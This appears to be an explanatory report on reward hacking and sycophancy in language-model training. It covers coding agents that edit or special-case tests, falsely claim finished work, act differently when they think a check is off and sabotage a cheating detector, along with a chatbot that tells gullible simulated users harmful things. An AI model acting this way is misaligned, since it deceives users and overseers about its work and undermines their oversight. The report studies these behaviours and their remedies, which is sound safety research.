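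The researchers made two altered versions of each task, using 349 repair tasks from real software projects and 103 shorter problems. In one version, they changed a single expected answer. In the other, they kept the original test and added one that required a different answer, so no ordinary program could pass both. For the repair tasks, they also confirmed that the known correct fix failed the altered tests.

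OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the repair tasks with one changed answer and 54 percent of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9 percent of the short problems with one changed answer. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 passed 49 and 50 percent of the contradictory repair tasks. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider mix of methods, such as treating the tested inputs as special cases or changing how the program compared two values.

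A pass shows that the agent broke its instructions, but not that it meant to. An agent might take the altered test for a correction to the description. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 said it followed the altered test to keep the software compatible with older versions. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding, and the judge model checking for cheating accepted it. Such judges caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on short problems but only 42 to 65 percent on repair tasks.

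The wording of the instructions strongly affected some models. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time under a looser prompt, but only 1 percent when the prompt told it to stop and explain any flawed test. On the repair tasks, stricter wording reduced its cheating rate only from 66 to 54 percent. Letting it hand the task to a person reduced the rate to 9 percent, although this did far less for Claude Opus 4.1.

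Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but made the agents worse at ordinary tasks. Giving the agents read-only access to the tests restored their performance on those tasks and prevented them from editing the tests, but they could still cheat in other ways.

These experiments measured finished models and did not train them, but they expose a problem with using tests as a reward. When a test is broken, an agent that cheats to pass it earns 1, while an agent that reports the fault earns 0. Training on tasks with faulty tests will therefore favour cheating unless developers also reward honest reports.

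### Cheating in newer models

Later results come from different tests, so they are not directly comparable with those of ImpossibleBench. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's own evaluations, gives cheating rates for Claude Mythos Preview and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. On impossible coding problems, Mythos Preview's rate fell from 37.5 to 20 percent when the prompt warned against cheating, and Opus 4.6's fell from 45 to 37.5 percent. On impossible screen tasks, the warning reduced Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3 to 3.8 percent, but Opus 4.6 cheated more often with the warning (31.6 percent) than without it (24 percent).

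*OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding* describes a test in which the evaluation group Apollo Research set models a programming task that could not be done. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished it 29 percent of the time, while GPT-5.4 did so 7 percent of the time. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the evaluation group METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate of any publicly tested model. METR's estimate of how long a task the model could handle ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

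Greater ability alone does not explain these differences. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes the institute (AISI) as finding that training techniques, including alignment training, substantially shape this behaviour. Asking a model about its conduct is also an unreliable check. In AISI's experiments, models described their attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time.

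The form of the reward can also affect how often a model cheats. *Why do models task game* describes giving DeepSeek v4 Pro the prime-number problem with six tests, one of which was wrong. An honest program earned 5/6 when the reward was the fraction of tests passed, and 0 when the reward required passing all six. The model cheated more often with the all-or-nothing reward.

In another experiment from the same work, DeepSeek's model had to make a web page load faster without changing how it looked, with the automatic check of both requirements switched off. The researchers took an attempt in which the model had submitted a page that looked wrong, and replayed it many times from just before that decision. The cheating stopped when they added a notice that the check was back on, while a notice that it was still off had little effect. This exact kind of cheating occurred in only 2 of 77 ordinary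 attempts, but the result shows that the model can adjust its behaviour to what it expects a check to catch.

### Clues left in the environment

An agent can also find an answer that the developers thought they had removed. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes this happening when the coding-assistant company Cursor trained its own coding model, Composer. For some exercises, an agent removed a feature from a working program while keeping the rest functional. Composer then had to write the feature again, and the feature's tests supplied the reward.

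In one exercise, Composer found a cache left by a Python code checker, worked out its format and recovered the name and inputs of a deleted function. In another, it reconstructed the interface of an outside library from compiled Java code. Composer still had to write the body of the deleted function, and a human programmer might well have searched for the same clues. But Cursor wanted the model to practise rebuilding features, and the tests gave the same reward when it recovered part of the answer instead. Cursor's agents for monitoring the model's behaviour helped to find these cases.

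The same weakness can inflate published test scores. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports that Cursor used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 to fix bugs that people had already fixed in public projects. In 63 percent of its successful attempts, Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix from the web or the project's history. When Cursor blocked these routes, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1 to 73 percent, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7 to 54 percent.

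Opus 4.8's score fell by much less than the share of fixes it had looked up, so it could evidently solve most of those bugs without help. But an agent rewarded for looking up fixes would get little practice at solving bugs. Sealing the environment removes this shortcut, though an assistant that also learns from its users can exploit their reactions too (see "Cursor's coding assistant, trained on what its users do").

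### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

A faulty test may cause harm beyond bad code. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They gave a pretrained model general knowledge of ways to cheat on tests, through either specially written documents or prompts. They then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training process, chosen because those methods would work on them.

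The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to behave worse in situations unrelated to passing tests, though nobody had rewarded it for doing so. When the researchers asked about its goals, it reasoned about concealing them in roughly half of its answers. It cooperated with fictional criminals. When the researchers had it work on the code for their study, it tried in 12 percent of attempts to sabotage a tool for detecting cheating.

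The researchers' explanation is that the model had already learned from human text to associate cheating with other bad conduct, so rewarding cheating made the rest more likely. One of their remedies, called inoculation prompting, supports this explanation. They told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these exercises. The model still cheated more than 99 percent of the time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. The reward was the same, so the difference must have come from what the cheating meant in context.

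Preventing the cheating also prevented the spread. Safety training worked only if it was varied enough. After training on ordinary chat conversations, the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved as an agent. Training on a wider range of situations helped in both settings. Inoculation takes little effort, but it leaves developers with a model that cheats, so it works best as a backup for loopholes they have missed.

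The study shows that ordinary coding rewards can produce this result, but it does not measure how often they do. The researchers had taught the model how to cheat and selected tasks where cheating was possible, while a typical training run also includes many tasks that reward honest work.

### Signs before the cheating starts

Developers would have a better chance of preventing the spread if they could predict the cheating. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for an early sign. They trained a coding model with 14 billion parameters against an incomplete set of tests with three deliberate loopholes, and measured its real performance with a complete set that did not affect the reward. The pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86 percent, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49 percent around step 100 and then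 fell to 12 percent.

At intervals, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each one was correct, whether the tests would accept it and what loophole it might exploit. Two other language models rated the answers. The model's ability to judge correctness passed the researchers' threshold at about step 27, its ability to predict test results at step 47 and its ability to explain loopholes at step 103. Sustained cheating began only at about step 164.

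The model also became less likely to reason that the same cheating solutions were correct, from 82 percent of cases at step 40 to 14 percent at step 200. By step 200, it acknowledged in 74 percent of cases that they were wrong.

A combined score for the three abilities predicted later cheating better than the current rate of cheating did. Versions of the model that cheated in fewer than 5 percent of attempts but had a high score were cheating in 37 percent twenty steps later. Versions that cheated in 15 to 30 percent but had a low score reached only 25 percent.

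Switching to the complete tests in the middle of training cut cheating from 40 to 3 percent, but the score hardly moved. When the researchers brought the faulty tests back 80 steps later, sustained cheating returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Training on the complete tests had reduced cheating without removing the model's knowledge of how to cheat. This is not surprising, since knowing a test's weaknesses does not lower the reward on complete tests, and the same knowledge is useful for writing better tests. The risk comes from returning a model with this knowledge to a test it can exploit.

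Beigi and colleagues also identified patterns in the model's internal activity that corresponded to the three abilities. Suppressing these patterns reduced cheating by 26 percentage points and barely affected coding accuracy when no tests were involved. But suppression also caused more ordinary failures, so the result is more useful as evidence that the patterns contribute to cheating than as a practical way to prevent it.

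The score also tracked misbehaviour on questions unrelated to coding, accounting for 77 percent of the variation in that misbehaviour between saved versions of the model. Both rose during training, so they could be correlated even if neither caused the other. The score rose about 45 steps earlier, so it might be useful as a warning, but the researchers tested it only in coding and with loopholes they had chosen themselves.

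## Cursor's coding assistant, trained on what its users do

Programmers who work with a coding assistant judge it by keeping some of its code and deleting or rewriting the rest. Cursor makes a code editor that can record these reactions, and has used them as rewards for two models: Tab, which completes code as the user types, and Composer, an agent that carries out whole requests. Most of what is known about the results comes from Cursor itself.

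### When a suggestion is worth showing

Each time a user types a character or moves the cursor, Cursor's Tab model predicts what they will do next. If the model is confident enough, the editor displays the prediction, and the user can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model has to learn when to suggest nothing.

A separate filter could make that decision. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe one that GitHub's assistant Copilot used in 2022. It calculated a score from eleven features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15 percent. Cursor instead trained Tab itself with a policy gradient, so that the model could make the decision using what it had learned about code.

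In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive exactly when p is above 25 percent. At 20 percent, showing a suggestion earns 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05 on average, so the model does better by showing nothing. At 40 percent, showing it earns 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15 on average. Developers can set any other threshold t by giving a reward of 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection.

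The reward comes directly from the user's keypress, so Cursor doesn't have to train a separate model to predict whether the user will accept a suggestion, although Tab presumably estimates this internally.

The retrained Tab, released in September 2025, makes 21 percent fewer suggestions than the previous model, and its acceptance rate is 28 percent higher. If people use the editor as much as before, they accept about the same number of suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but see fewer bad ones. For example, if users had accepted 300 of the old model's 1,000 suggestions and rejected 700, they would accept about 303 of the new model's 790 and reject 487.

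### Why Tab needed a new release every two hours

For Tab, on-policy data means users' reactions to suggestions from the current version of the model. If Cursor reused an old batch, it would have no evidence about the model's newer suggestions.

Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users before it can take the next training step. Jackson and colleagues say that releasing a version and collecting the next batch of data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million every two hours, so even a short interval yields plenty of data.

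But Cursor learns nothing about suggestions that Tab doesn't show. If the model stops making a useful kind of suggestion, users can't correct the mistake by accepting one. Policy gradient methods rely on some randomness in the model's behaviour to keep producing evidence about such suggestions, which here means occasionally showing users suggestions they will probably reject.

### What an acceptance is worth

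Under the simplified reward, three accepted closing brackets earn 2.25, while one accepted ten-line function earns 0.75. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes this problem with Copilot. A heavy focus on acceptance rates could favour many short, simple suggestions, so GitHub began to optimise also for the number of accepted characters that users kept. Cursor's actual reward also depends on a suggestion's size and on whether Tab can jump to another part of the code and suggest more changes there.

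Tencent, the Chinese technology company, went further and trained on the code that users ended up with. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records the text before and after the cursor when the model makes a suggestion. Once the user moves on to another part of the program, the system takes the code now between those two pieces of text. A language model trims it to the length of one suggestion, and the completion model learns to produce it. This is imitation rather than reinforcement learning, but it uses the same source of feedback. The acceptance rate for suggestions rose from 25.7 to 35.7 percent, and the model also improved for users outside the company.

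Outside attempts to reproduce Cursor's method have lacked the users it depends on. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a version in which a judge model scored completions from 0 to 10. Training raised the score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 4.5 to 6.9, above the 6.5 scored by a related model with 32 billion. Because a judge model replaced users in both training and testing, the experiment shows that such training can raise a judge's scores, but not that programmers would accept more of the code.

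### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer reads files, edits them and runs commands, so a user may be reacting to dozens of actions. Most of its training takes place in simulated sessions. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes rewards in these sessions for correct and concise code, smaller rewards for style and communication, and penalties for habits such as leaving its own to-do lists unfinished.

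A simulation can reproduce the user's computer quite well, but not the user. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how Cursor had begun to train Composer on real sessions as well. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current version, over billions of tokens of interaction.
2. Cursor converts these responses into rewards.
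3. Training adjusts all of the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests and releases it if there are no significant regressions.

The cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data almost entirely on-policy. Individual reactions are noisy, so each update needs a large batch of them.

One of the tests is CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions. The median task involves changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks, and the instructions are much shorter. Such tests are more likely to catch a version that has become worse at programming than one that has become slightly more annoying to work with.

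To measure the effect on users, Cursor ran A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different groups of people. The company reports these changes for Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

The improvements are modest. If the percentage is relative and 100 in every 1,000 users previously sent a complaint, about 97 would afterwards. Cursor gives no sample sizes, starting rates or margins of error. The first two measures also resemble the reactions that Composer's reward is based on, so they are better evidence that training raised the reward than that it made the code more correct.

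### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer exploited at least two faults in how Cursor turned reactions into rewards. The first involved tool calls, the structured requests an agent sends to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded every training example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never received a negative reward.

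A discarded example cannot reinforce anything, so the habit probably grew indirectly. Suppose the model makes a valid call 95 percent of the time on a hard task and a broken one 5 percent. Most of the valid calls end in failure, and the penalties reduce their probability to, say, 85 percent. The probability of a broken call then rises to 15 percent, and no penalty brings it back down. On easy tasks, valid calls earn positive rewards, so the habit does not spread there. Cursor fixed the fault by keeping examples with broken calls and treating them as negative.

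The second hack was harder to recognise because Cursor wants the agent to ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous. Part of the reward came from the edits that Composer made, and Composer learned to avoid the penalty for risky code by asking a question instead. The reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply.

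Tab's reward helps explain what went wrong. Tab gets 0 for showing nothing, which is more than the expected reward for a suggestion with a 20 percent chance of acceptance. Cursor deliberately chose the threshold above which Tab should show a suggestion. Composer could similarly avoid a risky edit by asking a clarifying question, but its reward didn't set a sensible threshold for doing so. If edits earned the same rewards as Tab's suggestions and a question earned −0.1, an edit would be better whenever its chance of acceptance exceeded 15 percent. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stop it, but has not published the new formula.

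### Whether users expose a hack

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on a live product gives a model more to exploit, since every step from recording a reaction to computing the reward can contain a fault. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users want their work done and will object if it isn't. Each attempted hack therefore "essentially becomes a bug report" that Cursor can use to improve the training.

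The argument is partly circular. Jackson and colleagues write that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition, but both hacks arose because it did not. A broken tool call may well have irritated the user, but Cursor was discarding that example.

Cursor found the second hack by tracking the share of responses that contained edits; the reward had not revealed this hack either. Developers can also track measures other than the reward in a simulation. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor noticed during simulated training that the model was leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or using the terminal and ignoring its other tools. Cursor sometimes added rewards to correct such behaviour.

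Real users still have an advantage, because they bring goals that nobody has to write down in advance. Training on live sessions also removes the difference between training and real use, which a model could exploit. In an interview published as Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, said that the model can sometimes detect that it is in a fake environment and then tries tricks to get a better reward.

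Cursor's argument is therefore strongest for faults that users notice quickly. If an edit breaks the program, the user will probably undo it or complain within minutes, and either reaction can lower the reward. Cursor still has to record the reaction correctly and check measurements that are not part of the reward.

### Code that survives with its faults

Users don't notice some faults in time to affect the reward. Suppose Composer writes a login page that works but lets an attacker read other people's passwords. The user tries the page, keeps the code and moves on, so the edit counts as a success. If the insecure version is also shorter and quicker to write, training may even favour it. Lalkaka's *Bots for the last mile* describes two agents that Cursor released in September 2026 to find problems later. One follows a change into production and looks for regressions, while the other searches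 the codebase for security problems. Their findings could in principle supply a delayed reward, though the announcement presents the agents as products for customers.

Users also keep code they know is flawed. If an edit works but duplicates an existing function, tidying it up may take ten minutes, and many people will leave it. Code that is just good enough to leave alone then earns the same reward as good code, so the model isn't trained to distinguish them. Tencent's method has the same weakness. Dong and colleagues call the code that remains "irrefutable ground truth", but it shows only that the user stopped changing it.

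Another problem with penalizing dissatisfied user messages is that an agent can avoid complaints by reassuring the user instead of doing better work. "The GPT-4o update that rewarded user approval" covers a case in which approval was part of the reward.

Independent research supports the use of persistence, within limits. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied about 38,000 conversations between programmers and agents built by OpenHands, an open-source project. For each piece of agent work, they measured the fraction of lines that remained when the change became part of the main codebase. If an agent wrote 40 lines and 30 remained, the survival score was 0.75.

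Reward models trained on this measure predicted success better than models trained on whether the team had accepted the change as a whole. Models trained only on benchmark tasks predicted real outcomes no better than chance, which supports Cursor's view that simulations miss something important. But the researchers could calculate survival for only 4 percent of the work, because they often could not trace an agent's code to a particular change. Cursor controls the editor and can probably follow many more edits. Neither company can use survival to distinguish a correct line of code from one with an undiscovered bug.

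### A test with separate measurements

Cursor's A/B results do not show whether learning from users makes an agent better at programming or only better at avoiding complaints. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, offers some evidence. The team used recorded sessions in which people had labelled the agent's response to each request as positive, neutral or negative. It trained one model to imitate all the responses equally and another to make the positive responses more likely and the negative ones less likely, then compared the two.

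On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software repairs that tests can check, the first model solved 54.2 percent of the tasks and the second solved 59.8 percent. On one of the company's internal benchmarks, the score rose from 14.8 to 28.1 percent. On repairs it failed to complete, the second model also wasted less effort and explained problems more clearly, according to a judge model. A pass-or-fail test would not have rewarded these improvements.

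Discarding the negative responses lowered the average score across three benchmarks from 41.8 to 37.2 percent, while giving them slightly less weight raised it to 44.4 percent. A response that annoyed a user may still contain a lot of competent code.

These results show that user feedback can improve skills it does not directly measure, but not that the improvement would last in a live cycle like Cursor's. The sessions had already been recorded, so the model could not learn to influence the people whose reactions would train it next. The Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward function stays effective as a model becomes more capable, and Cursor's two repairs fit that conclusion.

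### Feedback on longer tasks

When Jackson and colleagues described the five-hour cycle, most sessions were short and Composer received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. They expected agents to work unattended for longer, with users returning every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because users would be judging a finished result.

Clearer feedback on the result doesn't make it easier to find the action that caused a problem. The feedback also arrives late for on-policy training. With a new version every five hours, the model that began an eight-hour task is at least one version out of date by the time the user sees the result. A user who returns to thousands of changed lines may also check that the program runs but read little of the code, so more faults could go unnoticed.

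Cursor addressed the first of these difficulties in Composer 2.5. In an attempt with hundreds of tool calls, one call to a tool that does not exist hardly affects the final reward. Cursor therefore trains with hints, much as OpenClaw-RL does, and inserts a reminder of the available tools where the mistake occurred. This corrects a known kind of error without waiting for the user, but someone has to decide which behaviour needs a hint.

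Outside tests of Composer do not isolate the effect of training on users' reactions. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor's agent with Composer 2.5 averaged 6.7 minutes per task in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, faster than a competing agent with Claude Opus 4.8. That speed depends on the base model, the simulated training and the software around the model, as well as any reward from users.

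SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026, as Cursor (2026) announced. By then, Cursor and SpaceXAI had also used records of users' sessions to train Grok 4.5. The training data included trillions of tokens from real interactions between developers and agents, so that the model could learn how agents work inside a codebase. Learning from records in this way does not require a reward for each reaction.

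Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a later model's reinforcement learning run, which was longer and weighted towards problems that take many hours. The announcement does not mention rewards from live users. Cursor may still use them, but it can no longer count on a reaction within the hour when tasks take that long.

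## The GPT-4o update that rewarded user approval

Cursor can record whether a programmer keeps the agent's code. A company that runs a general chatbot seldom learns how the chatbot's advice turned out, but users can rate an answer by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button below it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that it had trained partly with a reward based on these ratings. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become too sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, especially through flattery or excessive agreement.

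### What OpenAI released and withdrew

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

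OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI gave more detail in a second explanation on 2 May. The update had combined several changes, including new uses of feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the ratings had probably amplified the shift.

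OpenAI did not explain what the primary signal measured or how much weight each reward had, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the problem came from the ratings. The new reward was almost certainly *fitted*, because during training the model writes answers that no user has rated, and something has to predict their ratings.

### The weight at which flattery wins

Suppose a user plans to quit a steady job and put all their savings into a friend's restaurant, and asks the chatbot for its opinion. A candid answer explains the risks, and a flattering one praises the user's courage. One reward, for quality, scores the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. A second reward, for predicted approval, scores them 0.5 and 0.8. Training combines the two using a weight w:

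reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

The candid answer receives a reward of 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.2w, which are equal at w = 0.4. Training favours the candid answer below that weight and the flattering one above it, even though the quality reward is always higher for the candid answer.

With the same numbers, two changes can each pass a test alone but fail it when combined. Suppose w starts at 0.3. One change raises it to 0.38. The other gives the chatbot a memory of the user's tastes, which makes its flattery more effective and raises the flattering answer's approval score to 0.9.

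| Version | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| More weight on approval | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Memory | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Both changes | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The effect of memory here is an assumption. OpenAI found that memory worsened sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) generalises this condition. To a first approximation, training makes a model more sycophantic when answers that endorse the user's belief earn a higher average reward than answers that don't. The paper proposes subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreeing answers, just large enough to stop agreement from increasing. In the example, a penalty of 0.03 would be enough to give the candid answer the higher reward again. But a developer who penalised all agreement equally would also discourage the model from agreeing with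 users who are right.

Sycophancy may also have sources other than ratings. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that some researchers have found it in models before any training on feedback, while others could not reproduce that result. It argues that the usual test, which counts how often a model changes its answer when a user objects, mixes up how strongly the objection moves the model with how firmly the model held its answer beforehand. Later training mostly changes how firmly the model holds its answer.

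### The tests it passed

Before the release, the results of OpenAI's automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good. Its safety tests focused on harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small group of users seemed to like the new version.

That last result was weak evidence for the same reason Cursor's A/B results were. OpenAI's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new version had been trained to improve.

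Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers warned that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the metrics, and it released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy and said that behaviour or personality problems could block a release, even if the evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also planned an early trial for volunteers and said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

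Users' reactions helped expose the problem once the model was public, as Cursor's developers would expect. But the change was conspicuous and affected hundreds of millions of people at once. Users might have kept giving good ratings to a milder shift.

### Hearts at three different weights

Meta has published the kind of measurements that OpenAI's accounts lack. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether users of the Meta AI chatbot would mark an answer with a heart. They used this *fitted* reward at three different weights, kept the weights of the helpfulness and safety rewards the same, and tested the resulting chatbots on real users.

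| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28 percent increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The goodbyes appeared because people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. In one case, a chatbot answered a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. The version that gave hearts the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original and scored lower on safety.

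Predicting users' reactions more accurately would not have solved this. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate at which real users gave hearts, and training on it led to more hearts. But the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals because users seldom reward them.

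### Finding the users who can be manipulated

About five months before OpenAI's update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed in simulation that training on user feedback could produce worse behavior than flattery. The experiments started with a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers, and after each round of training the new version talked to more users. The reward was *direct* because it was the simulated rating itself.

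The researchers chose four situations in which they expected problems. In the first, the model acted as a therapist to people who wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. In the second, it tried to book a trip with a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. In the third, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and in the fourth, they wanted the model to agree with their political views. When all the users gave ratings that rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. For example, the booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded.

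Most real people would not thank a therapist for encouraging an addiction, so the researchers made only 2 percent of the therapy users respond well to harmful encouragement. They gave these users backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The trained model gave these users harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice. Encouraging everyone would have earned bad ratings from the other 98 percent, so the model could earn the most reward by telling the two groups apart. The result also held when the two groups' backgrounds differed in ways other than gullibility.

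Selective behaviour like this is hard to catch. If 2 percent of users are susceptible, a developer who reads 100 conversations at random would expect to see only two with susceptible users. The model trained with that share of susceptible users scored the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. Reading its written reasoning was not a reliable way to detect the behaviour either, because the reasoning usually justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

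Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed in examples from standard safety training. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, harmful behaviour fell little, though the model did better on the safety tests. Then they had a separate judge model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but the therapist could still learn from borderline conversations the judge let through. The booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of travelling instead, which the judge was less likely to detect.

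These experiments show that training can lead a model to find susceptible users if they exist, but not how many real people would reward such treatment, because the researchers wrote the simulated users to reward it. The researchers also describe one of their four situations as unrealistic. They repeated the main result with other models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

### Approval without benefit

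A thumbs-up from a real user is grounded in one sense, because it is an event in the world that follows the answer. But it measures how the user feels at that moment, not whether the answer helped, which the user may not know yet or may never find out.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined this gap in more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. An automated classifier flagged conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a story of persecution or by writing all of the user's messages in a romantic dispute. The flagged conversations received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

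The ratings differed according to whether users noticed the harm. The share of positive ratings was still above average when users had visibly adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted on Claude's advice in ways that went against their values, often with signs of regret. Silver hoped that an agent would correct itself when it detected people's distress, but people who are happy with a false belief show no distress.

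The study could not compare these ratings with those the same users would have given a better answer, and people choose which conversations to rate. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary conversations. The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing the answer it scored highest from as many as 32 did not much change how often answers were harmful. Such a reward would do little to offset a second reward that favoured harmful answers.

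Experiments give firmer evidence about cause. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more candid one. Participants rated the sycophantic version about 9 percent higher in quality. Its users were also 25 percent more convinced that they were in the right and 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. The researchers did not follow up on what participants did afterward, and some participants may have been in the right. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), which describes the published version of this research, adds that participants rated both kinds of chatbot as equally objective, so they apparently did not notice the flattery and could not correct for it.

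### Asking later whether the advice worked

A defender of learning from users could reply that the problem is asking too early or asking the wrong question. A chatbot could check back after a week to find out whether the advice worked, just as Cursor checks whether code is still there.

The experiment by Liang and colleagues is the best evidence for this reply. On their scale of actual usefulness, shoppers scored −0.16 with the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and 0.43 with the one whose raters first saw a simulated outcome. The simulation did not use what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot could not improve the predicted outcome by making false promises. This protection holds even if the predictions are sometimes wrong. However, much of the advice people want has no test as clear as whether a television has 8K resolution.

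People's ratings of a chatbot's personality also change as they use it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied about 2,000 British adults who talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. At first they rated versions that tried to build a relationship 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than colder versions. By the twentieth conversation the difference was 4 points, so a reward based on later ratings would have favored warmth less.

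But people became more attached to the warmer versions even as the appeal faded, and a month of conversations did not measurably improve their psychological or social health. A slow signal can also be a bad one, because developers who measure long-term satisfaction by whether users come back may reward dependence. Meta chose hearts as a reward signal partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week, and its researchers suggest rewarding retention itself in future.

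*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) came closer to measuring whether advice works. In the study, 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Some discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Right after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group, so a reward based on immediate mood would have trained the chatbot to steer people towards hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the difference in mood had disappeared.

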